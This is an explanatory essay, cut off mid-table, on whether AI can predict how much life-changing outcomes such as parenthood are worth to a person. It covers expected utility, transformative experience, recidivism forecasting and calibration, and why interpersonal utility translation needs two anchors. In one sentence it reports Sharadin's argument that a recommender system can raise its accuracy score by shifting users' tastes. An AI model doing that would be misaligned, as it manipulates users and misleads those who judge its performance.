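# Predicting the value of outcomes with AI, and why utility scales need anchors

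## The question and the argument behind it

A person deciding whether to become a parent can ask an AI system to find out what childcare costs, estimate the chance of conceiving at a given age and summarise how parents describe their lives in surveys. She may also want it to estimate how much being a parent would be worth to her in particular. The philosopher Daniel Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, a paper in the journal *Synthese*, that AI systems often cannot supply this estimate, mainly because they lack examples to learn from rather than because they are not capable enough. They would need records of what an outcome was worth to other people, in a form that carries over to the person asking, and he thinks such records mostly do not exist.

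The argument joins a point about measurement to an older puzzle about life-changing choices. Both presuppose a particular picture of rational choice.

### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the prevailing standard for rational choice when outcomes are uncertain, though it has rivals. It works with two numbers for each outcome that an option could lead to: a probability, and a utility, which is a number for how much the outcome is worth to the person choosing. The person multiplies the two numbers for each outcome and adds up the products:

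expected utility of an option = sum over its outcomes of (probability × utility)

The rational choice is the option with the highest total. If several options tie for the top, any of them will do.

A diner is choosing between a shellfish restaurant and a pasta restaurant and does not know whether she is allergic to shellfish. Villiger, who uses a similar case, puts the chance of an allergic reaction at roughly 3%. Suppose she values a plate of pasta at 60, a good shellfish dinner at 80 and an allergic reaction at −500 (the utilities are invented). Pasta is certain, so its expected utility is 60. The expected utility of shellfish is 0.97 × 80 + 0.03 × (−500) = 62.6, so she should eat the shellfish. If a reaction would be worse for her, say −700, the expected utility of shellfish falls to 56.6 and she should have the pasta. The probabilities are the same in both versions, so to choose she needs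 to know how bad a reaction would be, not just that it would be bad.

A decision of this kind needs beliefs about four things:

- what the options are;
- which outcomes each option can lead to;
- how probable those outcomes are;
- how much value they would yield.

An AI system can assist with every item. It can list the restaurants within a ten-minute walk, point out that an allergic reaction is a possible outcome, find studies of how common the allergy is, and find descriptions by people who have had a reaction. For the last item, the diner uses those descriptions to judge for herself how bad a reaction would be for her. Villiger allows ordinary choosers a fair amount of approximation, ignorance and error in all of this, because otherwise hardly any human choice would count as rational.

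### When the chooser cannot know the value

For some choices, the fourth item seems to be blank. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) describes a couple who can have a child and decide whether to do so in the way their culture recommends, by reflecting on what having a child would be like and comparing that with life without children. She argues that a choice made this way is not rational, whether or not they choose to have a child.

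Paul starts with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who knows all the science of colour but has never seen any, because she has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson designed the case for a debate about whether all facts are physical, but Paul needs only the modest lesson that, in practice, people can't learn what some experiences are like without having them. Before she leaves, Mary cannot tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly, so she has no basis for putting a value on seeing it.

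Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative when it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. She holds that having a first child is such an experience, and that looking after a niece or listening to other parents is no substitute. An experience is personally transformative when it changes the person herself, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite is usually only epistemically transformative, while parenthood is both for most people. In a transformative choice, the chooser cannot value the outcome beforehand because she can learn what it is like only by living it, and the outcome may also change what she values.

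Paul argues that a prospective parent cannot determine the value of parenthood even roughly. Remaining childless does not avoid the problem, because a person who rejects an option of unknown value has not compared it with anything either. A guess may turn out to be right, but on Paul's view that would not make it reasonable. The special rules for deciding under ignorance do not help. For example, maximin, which says to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities but still requires the values of the outcomes.

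Villiger (2024) surveys several objections to this in *Transformative Experience*. Some philosophers think parenthood is similar enough to familiar experiences for people to imagine it approximately. Others think values unrelated to what an experience is like can often settle the choice. Paul replies that the unknown experiential value might be large enough to outweigh them. Still others think the chooser can learn from parents' testimony. Villiger also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This is a bigger problem for Paul if ordinary forecasts are good enough to choose by than if both kinds of forecast are poor.

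Personal transformation raises a separate problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a prospective parent who cares little about sleep but comes to value it very differently once an infant needs feeding through the night. Expected utility theory does not determine whether she should choose by her current values or her later ones. Villiger regards this as a normative question that no prediction could answer.

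### Villiger's argument

If the chooser cannot work out the value of parenthood, a system trained on the reports of many thousands of parents looks like the obvious remedy. Villiger denies that it is one. He does not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. A system that predicts values has to learn from data that contain values. Its label, the recorded answer that it is trained to predict, would have to be how much the outcome was worth to each person in the data.
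2. In expected utility theory that value is a utility, and utilities lie on an interval scale. The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius, and only ratios of differences carry meaning.
3. Other people's utilities therefore tell the chooser nothing until at least two anchors connect their scales with hers. An anchor is a pair of values, one on each person's scale, that correspond to each other.
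4. Such anchors seem not to exist.
5. The data that do exist, ratings and observed choices, are imperfect substitutes for utilities.

From this he concludes that an AI system cannot fill the gap in a transformative choice, and so cannot make the choice rational.

The diner illustrates the second premise. She could double all her numbers, or add 100 to each, without changing any comparison between her options, because the numbers are meaningful only in relation to one another. Suppose that a mother's utility for parenthood is 70. On her scale, that might be close to the best thing in her life, or less valuable than a decent meal. Converting it to the chooser's scale requires two known correspondences between the scales, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Villiger takes this requirement from a 2020 paper by Isaacs.

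The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which gets the least support. Villiger states it in a single sentence, hedged with "seem", and moves on to the substitutes without examining any candidate anchors. Someone who found two good anchors could then infer the chooser's utilities from other people's, even if nothing else in the argument changed.

Ratings are the more promising substitute. People can rate how much they like an outcome on a seven-step scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". A system could then learn to predict, for example, that someone with a certain profile would probably give parenthood a six. Villiger has three worries about this. The steps may not be equally far apart, which matters because an expected-utility calculation multiplies and adds the numbers as if they were evenly spaced. The people in the data may not understand the words as the chooser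 does. Liking an outcome is also only part of what makes it valuable, but asking people directly for its "value" would be too abstract to be much use.

A system can learn to predict choices without numerical values for the options. A streaming service, for example, can learn which film a subscriber will pick without learning how much she values any film. Villiger thinks this gets harder as the options become less alike. He expects a choice between two films to be easier to predict than one between watching a film and cleaning the bathroom, because people less often face ready-made menus of options like the second pair. He thinks the method is pointless for transformative choices, because people's choices don't reveal which option was better for them if they didn't know this when they chose.

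He also argues that, even with usable data, a prediction about one person would still generalise from a reference class, the group of similar people whose data the system draws on, so the values guiding the choice would not be that person's own. He extends this even to proposed tools that would predict a patient's treatment preferences partly from her own emails and posts. This argument and the one about anchors are independent, so either could fail without the other.

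### What the argument assumes

Villiger sets aside the biases and errors of actual AI systems and assumes that, where the relevant data exist, a system draws the correct conclusions from them. He does not require its predictions to be perfectly accurate, but he assumes that the people using them are rational and can judge roughly how accurate they are. A more capable model would not avoid his negative conclusion, because he already assumes that the system uses its data well. A critic would have to find data that he overlooked or show that one of his premises is false.

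Ji (2026) makes a related claim, without the measurement theory, in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Ji argues that a model can rank life paths but cannot remove the uncertainty a person faces in entering a future whose value may change with the experience.

Villiger's other main assumption is a realist reading of utilities, on which they are real mental states that come before a person's preferences and explain them. Paul adopts the same reading, and suggests in a footnote that a utility might be the strength of someone's preference for an outcome, or their perception of how good it is.

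Many decision theorists, and most economists, interpret the numbers differently. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a small set of axioms, her choices can be represented as if she were maximising expected utility. *Choice and the relative pleasure of consequences* (2000) explains that, on the view that grew out of this result, A has more utility than B because people prefer A, rather than the reverse. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, calls this the preference-first conception and contrasts it with a deliberative one, on which a person can consult her utilities to form or justify her preferences.

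If utilities only summarise preferences, Paul's puzzle loses its force, as Pettigrew points out, because the theory no longer requires anyone to know an outcome's value before choosing. A decision to have a child is rational as long as the chooser's preferences satisfy the axioms. An AI system would also have no hidden quantity behind the preferences to estimate, so a good prediction of what someone would choose, including among gambles, would be a good prediction of her utilities. But the theory has little to offer the person in the opening example. She asked for help because she did not know what she preferred, and on this view she has no utilities that could tell her.

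Utilities that merely summarise preferences are still on an interval scale. Pettigrew notes that the axioms fix a person's utilities only up to an affine transformation, which leaves the zero and the unit free, so premises 2 and 3 hold on this reading. They are less secure on the realist reading, even though Villiger prefers it. If a utility is a real quantity in the mind, it could have more structure than the formal theory records. Temperature has an absolute zero even though the Celsius scale puts its zero elsewhere, and strength of preference might likewise have a natural zero or unit that people share. Realism alone does not establish that such anchors exist, but Villiger, who says they are missing, does not argue that a real quantity of this kind would lack them.

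### Where Villiger thinks AI does help

Villiger accepts many uses of AI in decision-making. He thinks it makes deciding faster and more accurate in what he calls easy choices, where a person can in principle rank all her options. A weather forecast is more reliable than a look at the sky for deciding whether to take an umbrella. A film recommendation gives her a more precise idea of how much she is likely to enjoy a film she has not seen, and it saves her from searching through thousands of titles. A chatbot can also ask questions that help her clarify what she values, without predicting the value for her. Villiger also sees a role for AI in some hard choices, such as one between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher, where neither career is better and yet they are not equally good. A conversation with a chatbot may help a person in that position find a reason that she is willing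 to make her own.

These concessions are consistent with the argument. Utilities for films, like those for parenthood, lie on an interval scale, and a stranger's number for a film is no more informative by itself. But someone choosing a film has seen others, perhaps by the same director, and can estimate its value from her own experience instead of translating someone else's number. The missing anchors matter when she has no such experience, as in Villiger's recurring example of parenthood.

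## Predicting a probability and predicting a value

Villiger introduces the difficulty of predicting values by first describing a prediction that works. Justice systems have used AI for more than fifteen years to estimate how likely a convict is to reoffend. The AI learns from records of earlier convicts and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which a judge can read as a probability.

### From records to a probability

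In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held a public contest to forecast reoffending. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which covered more than 25,000 people whom the state of Georgia released from prison on parole from 2013 to 2015. The data form a table with one row per person. Most columns hold inputs, such as sex, age group, education, the crime of conviction and the number of earlier arrests. For the first year's forecast, the label is 1 if police arrested the person for a new felony or misdemeanour during that year and 0 if not.

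Learning from a table like this is called supervised learning. The program starts with a formula that turns the inputs in a row into a number, using quantities the program can adjust. It runs the formula on labeled rows, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the quantities to shrink the gap, and repeats many times.

All the labels are 0 or 1, so the program never sees a probability. It produces probabilities anyway because people with identical inputs must get the same output. Suppose 100 people have the same inputs and police arrested 31 of them. If the formula's output for all of them is f, the total squared error is

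31 × (1 − f)² + 69 × f²

which is smallest when f = 0.31, the share of the group with a label of 1.

The organisers released the labels for a random 70% of the people and asked for forecasts for the other 30%, about 7,800 people. A model can do well on the first group by memorising the labels, so only the second group tests whether it has learned anything that holds for new people.

### Checking the forecasts

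If a parolee's forecast probability of arrest is 0.3 and police arrest him, the forecast was not necessarily bad. Forecasts like this can only be judged as a set. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines forecasts for a set of events as calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. For example, if 100 events each have a forecast of 0.6, about 60 of them should happen.

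Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose that police rearrest six out of 20 parolees. One forecaster gave all 20 a probability of 0.3. Another gave ten of them 0.5, and police arrested five of those; she gave the other ten 0.1, and police arrested one. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second has told a parole officer much more about whom to watch. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a set of probability forecasts, captures the difference:

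Brier score = (1/n) × sum of (forecast − outcome)²

The first forecaster scores (6 × 0.7² + 14 × 0.3²) / 20 = 0.21. The second scores (10 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.17. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 0.5 for everyone always scores 0.25.

The contest used this score. For men in the first year after release, forecasting the average rate for all parolees scored 0.215. Using separate averages for each combination of sex, race and age lowered the score only to 0.210. The best winning entry scored 0.190, about a tenth less error than the separate averages. That is a modest gain for a contest with cash prizes, but anyone can measure it because each man was either arrested or not. Circo and Wheeler (2025) have since replicated their own prize-winning entry in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*.

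A general-purpose language model can make forecasts without labelled cases for the particular task. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a tournament in which language models compared ventures in pairs and predicted which would be more successful at raising funds. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in nearly four out of five comparisons, while the best human forecasters were right in three out of five. The researchers needed the actual fundraising results to measure this, so even if a capable model could do without labels in training, people would still need them to find out whether to trust it.

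### Stand-in labels and reference classes

Probability forecasts have their own problems, because the label may not match the outcome of interest. Contestants were supposed to predict reoffending, but the label recorded arrests. People commit crimes without being caught, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the forecasts of a model trained on arrests will reflect policing as well as crime. They could be perfectly calibrated for arrest and still be wrong about reoffending.

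The labels also cover only people Georgia released. If a parole board considers a prisoner unlike anyone it has released before, the table holds little evidence about him. Data on parenthood have a similar gap, since only people who became parents can report what it was like.

A person's predicted probability also depends on the choice of reference class. In the contest's training data, about 30% of all parolees were arrested again within a year, as were 31% of the men and 42% of the men aged 18 to 22. Each figure is correct for its group, and each could serve as the probability for a 20-year-old man leaving prison in Georgia. Adding more detail does not settle which probability to use. Höltgen points out that two models can use the same inputs and data, be equally accurate on average, and still give the same person different probabilities.

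Höltgen does not regard this as a defect. He holds that a probability is the output of a prediction method and never a property of the event itself, so one should pick a method that one can expect to be calibrated on the cases one cares about. Whether or not he is right about probability in general, his view bears on Villiger's complaint that a predicted value would come from a reference class and so would not be the person's own. The parolee's 42% is not his own in that sense either, but it is still informative. The complaint counts against predicted values in particular only if there is a further reason why values must come from the person.

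Researchers can still check a forecast of arrest despite these problems. If they distrust arrests as a label, they can use convictions instead, or ask people in confidence what they have done, and compare the results.

### What would go in the label column

Now suppose each row describes a parent, and the system has to predict how much being a parent has been worth to that person. The inputs can be much the same as before, such as age, income and education. Villiger considers utilities, ratings and choices as possible data, which differ in what an observer could record.

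| Label | Who can observe it | Unit | What would show a forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Nobody directly, though a person may be able to judge her own | Each person's own | A different utility for the same person, on the same scale |
| Rating | The person gives it, and anyone can read it | Steps on a printed scale | She ticks a different box |
| Choice | Anyone who sees it or has a record of it | None | She picks a different option |

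Even scoring forecasts of utilities is a problem when people use different scales. If a system predicts 70 for a mother and her own figure turns out to be 60, the squared error is 100. If she had used numbers ten times as large, with the forecast scaled to match, the squared error would be 10,000, although her life and the quality of the forecast would be the same. An average over many parents would mostly reflect the errors for those who use big numbers. A person could sensibly score forecasts of her own utilities on her own scale, but a system that learns from others needs rows from different people. The labels for arrest don't have this problem because a 1 stands for the same kind of event in every row.

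Predictions of ratings can be scored in much the same way as the predictions in the contest. If a system gives each of 100 parents an 80% chance of ticking one of the top two boxes, about 80 of them should do so, and the Brier score applies as before. A good score would show that the system predicts ticks well, but people who tick the same box may not value parenthood equally, much as an arrest may not reflect a crime. This problem is probably harder to solve for ratings, because a witness or a confession can reveal a crime, while the evidence about how much someone values being a parent is mostly what she says and does. Researchers could check whether parents who give high ratings also say they would have children again. Agreement would be some reason to trust the ratings, though Villiger's worry about uneven steps would remain.

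Choices are the easiest to record. A forecast of a choice is a probability forecast, with 1 for "had a child" and 0 for "did not", so anyone can test its calibration. But it doesn't show how much the person values the outcome, because a 90% chance that someone will choose to have a child could reflect a strong preference or a weak but very common one. The calibration test can also mislead. Villiger cites Sharadin's argument that a recommender system can become more accurate by changing what its users like, since people tend to grow fond of what they see repeatedly. Its score would improve just as if it had learned their tastes better.

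Ratings and choices are only substitutes for utilities, as Villiger says, but that alone does not show that AI cannot fill the gap. The contest's organisers also settled for a substitute. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on how closely it tracks what it replaces and on what it will be used for.

### Probabilities plus somebody's utilities

Since probabilities are much easier to check, it would be convenient if a chooser needed only good probabilities from a system. Höltgen proves a result close to this. Under a certain kind of calibration, a person can work out in advance the total utility she will actually get from a series of decisions, not just the expected total.

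One example is the decision whether to carry an umbrella. With an umbrella, a rainy day has a utility of 0 and a dry day −1, for the nuisance of carrying it. Without one, a dry day has a utility of 0 and a rainy day −3. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the expected utility is p − 1 with the umbrella and −3p without it, so taking the umbrella is better whenever p is above 0.25.

Suppose the forecast is 0.1 on ten days and 0.6 on another ten. She leaves the umbrella at home on the first ten days and expects 10 × (−0.3) = −3. She carries it on the other ten and expects 10 × (−0.4) = −4. If the forecasts are calibrated at each level, it rains on one of the first ten days, for a value of −3, and four of the other ten are dry, for a value of −4. Her actual total is −7, exactly as predicted. She could predict it without knowing which days would be wet, because she needed only the number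 of wet days at each forecast level. Always carrying the umbrella would have given −13, and never carrying it −21.

Calibration over the whole set of events is not enough for this. Imagine two events, each with a forecast of 0.5, of which one happens. The forecasts add up to 1, as they should. But if one event is worth 100 to her and the other is worth 1, the predicted total is 50.5 and the actual total is either 100 or 1. Höltgen therefore requires the forecasts to be calibrated separately on each set of events with equal utility. In his notation, yᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it does not, pᵢ is its forecast, and uᵢ(1) and uᵢ(0) are the person's utilities for the two outcomes. The condition guarantees that

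sum of [yᵢ·uᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)·uᵢ(0)] = sum of [pᵢ·uᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)·uᵢ(0)]

The left side is the utility she actually receives, and the right side is the total of her expected utilities. The proof groups all terms with the same utility. Within a group the utility is constant, so only the number of events matters, and calibrated predictions give the right number. Höltgen also shows that approximate calibration yields approximately correct totals.

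The utilities of −1 and −3 are assumptions of the example, and the general result also takes a utility function for each event as given. This is sensible for weather, because a forecaster who is calibrated at every level of probability can serve both people who hate getting wet and people who hate carrying umbrellas without knowing which is which. A prospective parent does not have utilities to supply, and she is unlikely to make the decision often enough for the result to apply. Höltgen thinks calibration is too much to hope for on a handful of grave choices, such as between treatments for breast cancer, but he holds that a method's good record still gives some reason to trust a single forecast.

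*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) shows how much a decision can depend on the utilities, using illustrative figures for a clinic that is deciding whether to use AI to read scans for cancer. Finding a cancer has a utility of 2, missing one −10, a false alarm −1 and a correct all-clear 1. With these numbers, the clinic's expected utility is 0.18 without AI and 0.40 with it. The paper then adds utilities for credit and blame, including −30 when a review finds that a clinician using AI missed a cancer she would have caught unaided. The expected utility of using AI drops to about 0.15, so the clinic would do better without it, even though the diagnoses are as accurate as before.

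Lehner and Yeo worry more about estimating the probability that clinicians would have been right without the AI than about eliciting the utilities, because experts tend to overrate their own accuracy. To elicit the utilities, one can ask clinicians, for example, whether three cancers found thanks to the AI would make up for one missed because of it. Probabilities are easier to check when the outcome is recorded, but there is usually no record of what someone would have decided in other circumstances.

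### Prediction and judgement

Economists have made a similar distinction for reasons that have little to do with transformative experience. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue that the recent progress in AI is progress in prediction, by which they mean using known information to generate new information. A decision also requires what they call judgement, which means working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. Textbook models of choice take these payoffs as given, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person has to spend time and effort discovering them.

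One of their examples is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If it knows whether the payment is fraudulent, the decision is easy. If it has only a probability, it must also know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a fraud through. Suppose the first mistake costs $10 and the second $190 (the figures are invented). The bank should then refuse any payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud. If refusing an honest customer costs $60 instead, the threshold rises to 24%.

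They also build a model in which prediction can be useless without judgement. Suppose a safe action yields 2 and a risky one yields either 10 or −10, and the decision-maker has not worked out which it yields in each situation. If she thinks the two equally likely in every situation, the risky action is worth 0 on average, so she chooses the safe one. A perfect forecast of the situation does not help her, because she still does not know what the risky action would yield in it. If she also works out the payoff, she can choose the risky action when it yields 10 and the safe one otherwise, which averages 6 before subtracting the cost of working it out.

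Agrawal and colleagues say that finding the payoffs "is not a prediction problem", and add that AI at the time had no way to impute a human's utility function. That seems too strong. Methods for inferring a person's goals from her behaviour, though limited, date back to at least 2000. Part of the bank's problem is also a prediction problem. Its accounts record what past frauds cost, so it can use those dollar amounts as labels to train a system to predict the cost of the next one.

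Their position is also less strict than that sentence suggests. Later in the chapter they note that people can encode judgement in a machine when they know what it should do in each situation, as with self-driving cars. They add that better prediction may lead people to exercise more judgement, which creates opportunities to study it and perhaps to program it. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) conjecture about what happens when AI learns to predict human judgement. With enough examples, predicting judgement becomes ordinary supervised learning. A bank could train a model on thousands of its fraud officers' decisions, using each decision as a label. The model would then predict what an officer would do, and would repeat the officers' mistakes.

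Agrawal has since drawn a sharper line between prediction and judgement. According to the summary of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), he holds that machines excel at prediction but only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. The earlier work describes the line better, because it allows the line to move as examples of judgement accumulate.

Parenthood is a hard case on this account too. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, describe experience as one way for a decision-maker to discover payoffs, and say that AI can help her learn from it. A fraud officer gets that experience every working day, but someone deciding whether to have a first child has none, and other parents' judgements are not measured in a common unit, as the bank's losses are.

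## Why a utility number needs two anchors

Economists usually measure how much a person values an outcome with the standard gamble, in which they ask what risk she would take to get something better. The resulting number describes her preferences precisely, but it also depends on the scale's zero point and unit, which her preferences don't determine, so nobody can compare it directly with someone else's number.

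### Measuring a utility with a gamble

The standard gamble needs a best outcome, a worst outcome and one in between whose utility is unknown. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, gives an example in which the best outcome has a utility of 10 and the worst a utility of 0. The person compares the middle outcome, for certain, with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. When p is close to 1 she prefers the gamble, and when it is close to 0 she prefers the certain outcome. At some p in between she finds the two exactly as good. If that happens at 75%, the utility of the middle outcome is

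0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5

Randell also describes someone who would love to travel. The best outcome is a trip round the world, the worst is no travel, and the middle one is a visit to Italy. If she finds Italy as good as an 80% chance of the world trip, Italy has a utility of 8. If she finds it only as good as a 20% chance, Italy has a utility of 2, and she doesn't think it much better than staying at home.

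The method can also assign utilities outside the range of the outcomes it starts with. Suppose the traveller hears of a voyage to Antarctica and likes it more than the world trip. If she finds a guaranteed world trip exactly as good as a 50% chance of Antarctica and a 50% chance of no travel, then half of Antarctica's utility is 10, so its utility is 20.

In the first example, the 75% came from the person's answer, but the interviewer chose the 10 and the 0. With 100 and 0 instead, the same answer would have given a utility of 75, and with 30 and −10 it would have given 20.

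### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

These numbers would be of little use if they applied only to the gambles that produced them. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, they apply to every gamble over the same outcomes, as long as the person's preferences obey its axioms. There are four, according to abramdemski, in *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong. In plain terms they are:

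- completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good;
- transitivity: if she likes a first gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third;
- continuity: if one outcome is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second;
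- independence: if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

Continuity guarantees that the standard gamble has an answer. Independence lets her answers about simple gambles carry over to complicated ones.

Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, states the result for a finite list of outcomes o₁ to oₘ. If a person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms, there is a function U that gives each outcome a number, such that she prefers a gamble with probabilities p₁ to pₘ to one with probabilities q₁ to qₘ exactly when

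p₁U(o₁) + … + pₘU(oₘ) > q₁U(o₁) + … + qₘU(oₘ)

When she finds the gambles equally good, the two sides are equal.

Bonanno shows how the theorem can predict a choice even when nobody knows the utilities. Susan has to compare gambles over three outcomes, with unknown utilities a, b and c. She prefers a 25% chance of the second and a 75% chance of the third to a 20% chance of the first and an 80% chance of the third. By the theorem, 0.25b + 0.75c is greater than 0.2a + 0.8c. Subtracting 0.75c from both sides and dividing by 0.25 gives

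b > 0.8a + 0.2c

So Susan will also prefer the second outcome for certain to an 80% chance of the first and a 20% chance of the third.

The theorem guarantees that some set of utilities fits her preferences, but many other sets fit equally well. Take any utilities u that fit, and replace each one by v = a·u + b, where a is above zero. For a gamble with probabilities pᵢ, the new expected utility is

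sum of pᵢ × (a·uᵢ + b) = a × (sum of pᵢ × uᵢ) + b

because the probabilities add up to 1. The change multiplies the expected utility of every gamble by the same positive number and then adds the same constant, so whichever gamble was better before is still better. This kind of replacement is a positive affine transformation.

Other replacements can keep the order of the outcomes and still misrepresent the person. Squaring 10, 7.5 and 0 gives 100, 56.25 and 0. The best outcome still comes first and the worst last. But a 75% chance of the best outcome now has an expected utility of 75, well above the 56.25 for the middle outcome, although she finds the two equally good. To fit her preferences, any new set of numbers v must satisfy

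v(middle) = 0.75 × v(best) + 0.25 × v(worst)

Someone can choose v(best) and v(worst) freely, as long as v(best) is higher. Those two choices then determine v(middle) and the utility of every other outcome. This is why utilities lie on an interval scale, and why converting between two people's scales requires two pieces of information.

### Two thermometers

Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same two ways. Water freezes at 0 °C or 32 °F and, at normal pressure, boils at 100 °C or 212 °F. The slope between the scales is (212 − 32) / (100 − 0) = 1.8, so a Fahrenheit reading is 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32. We can't call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But on both scales, warming a room from 20 °C to 40 °C raises its temperature by twice as much as warming it from 10 °C to 20 °C, since the rises in Fahrenheit are 36 and 18 degrees.

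Readings from a thermometer with unfamiliar markings are easy to convert to Celsius. Someone can put it next to a Celsius thermometer in melting ice, then in boiling water, and write down both readings each time. This works because both thermometers respond to the same temperature.

Two friends can go on the same holiday, but it may be worth far more to one than to the other. To use the holiday as an anchor for both their utility scales, we have to know whether it is worth the same to both and, if not, how much the value differs. That requires an interpersonal comparison, a claim about how one person's gain, loss or level of well-being compares with another's. The standard gamble cannot supply one, because each friend only compares the holiday with other things in their own life.

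### Translating Ana's utility into Ben's

Ana is a parent and Ben is not. Each has utilities for a quiet evening at home and for a holiday, and Ana also has one for parenthood.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Evening at home | 20 | 2 |
| Parenthood | 50 | ? |
| Holiday | 60 | 10 |

Suppose someone has established that the evening is worth as much to Ana as to Ben, and that the same is true of the holiday. Ana's 20 then corresponds to Ben's 2 and her 60 to his 10. The translation has the form

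value on Ben's scale = a × (value on Ana's scale) + b

and the two anchors give two equations:

2 = 20a + b
10 = 60a + b

Subtracting the first from the second gives 8 = 40a, so the slope a is 0.2. The intercept b is then 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2. Parenthood translates to 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8.

This 8 is the utility Ben would assign to something worth as much to him as parenthood is to Ana. Parenthood itself may be worth more or less than 8 to him, because he may care about different things. Whether he can learn anything about his own values from hers is a separate question.

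Now suppose only the evening serves as an anchor. The translation must turn 20 into 2, but its slope could be any positive number, so parenthood comes out as

2 + a × (50 − 20) = 2 + 30a

Parenthood translates to 2.3 with a slope of 0.01 and to 302 with a slope of 10, and every number above 2 is possible. Ben would know that Ana gets more from parenthood than he gets from an evening at home, but not whether the difference is trivial or enormous. With no anchors, parenthood translates to 50a + b, which can be any number.

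An anchor can use a different outcome for each person. If an evening with her sister is worth as much to Ana as a football match is to Ben, that pair of values can be an anchor. But the two anchors must be at different levels, because two at the same level give the same information and leave the slope unknown. A third anchor can be used to check the first two. If the first two imply that a value of 40 for Ana corresponds to 6 for Ben, but someone has good reason to think it corresponds to 4, at least one of the three anchors is wrong.

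The slope alone is enough to convert differences in utility from one scale to another. If Ben knew only that the slope was 0.2, he could work out that the 30 points Ana gains by moving from the evening to parenthood equal 6 points on his scale, but he could not place either outcome on it. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) requires only a shared unit for utilities to count as comparable.

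Villiger takes the two-anchor requirement from Yoaav Isaacs's *The Problems of Transformative Experience*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. Villiger calls other people's utilities "completely useless" by themselves. This is right if the aim is to find the corresponding number on one's own scale, and it follows from the measurement theory alone.

According to Villiger's 2024 survey, Isaacs thinks standard decision theory can treat transformative choices as ordinary choices with a lot of uncertainty. Randell adds that, on Isaacs's view, a person's present utilities can already take account of what she will value later. One can therefore accept the two-anchor requirement and still think a prospective parent can choose rationally, because her own uncertain estimates may be good enough even if she can't translate anyone else's onto her scale.

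### The ratio that survives rescaling

Ana's numbers do contain something that no rescaling can change. On her scale, parenthood lies three-quarters of the way from the evening to the holiday:

(50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 30 / 40 = 0.75

If she multiplies all her numbers by 3 and adds 7, or if someone translates them to Ben's scale, the ratio stays the same.

| Scale | Evening | Parenthood | Holiday | Ratio of differences |
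|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's original numbers | 20 | 50 | 60 | 30 / 40 = 0.75 |
| Multiplied by 3, plus 7 | 67 | 157 | 187 | 90 / 120 = 0.75 |
| Translated to Ben's scale | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 / 8 = 0.75 |

A ratio of utility differences stays the same if you add a constant to every utility or multiply every utility by the same factor. The constant cancels in each subtraction, and the factor cancels in the division.

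The ratio of two utilities can change from one scale to another. The utility of parenthood divided by that of the evening is 2.5 on the first scale, about 2.3 on the second and 4 on the third. If Ana said that parenthood was worth two and a half times as much to her as an evening at home, that figure would depend on where she had set zero.

The 0.75 is also the probability in a standard gamble. If Ana's utilities are right, she should find parenthood as good as a 75% chance of the holiday and a 25% chance of the evening. Someone could check this by asking her, and she wouldn't need to know anything about Ben to answer.

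The ratio also determines how much an error in an anchor changes the result. Suppose the holiday is actually worth more to Ana than to Ben, so that her 60 corresponds to 12 on his scale instead of 10. Parenthood then translates to 9.5 instead of 8, so an error of 2 in the anchor caused an error of 1.5 in the result, or 0.75 times as much. But parenthood may be worth far more to a parent than any holiday. If Ana gave it 260, the ratio would be (260 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 6. Parenthood would translate to 50 with the original anchors and 62 with the corrected ones, so the same error of 2 would cause an error of 12. Everyday pleasures are probably the easiest things to compare between people, but they may make poor anchors for outcomes that matter much more.

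### Adding up numbers from different people

Pooling data from many people without anchors can reverse a recommendation. Suppose Ana and Ben each have utilities for two options, X and Y.

| | Ana | Ben | Total | Ben's numbers × 10 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
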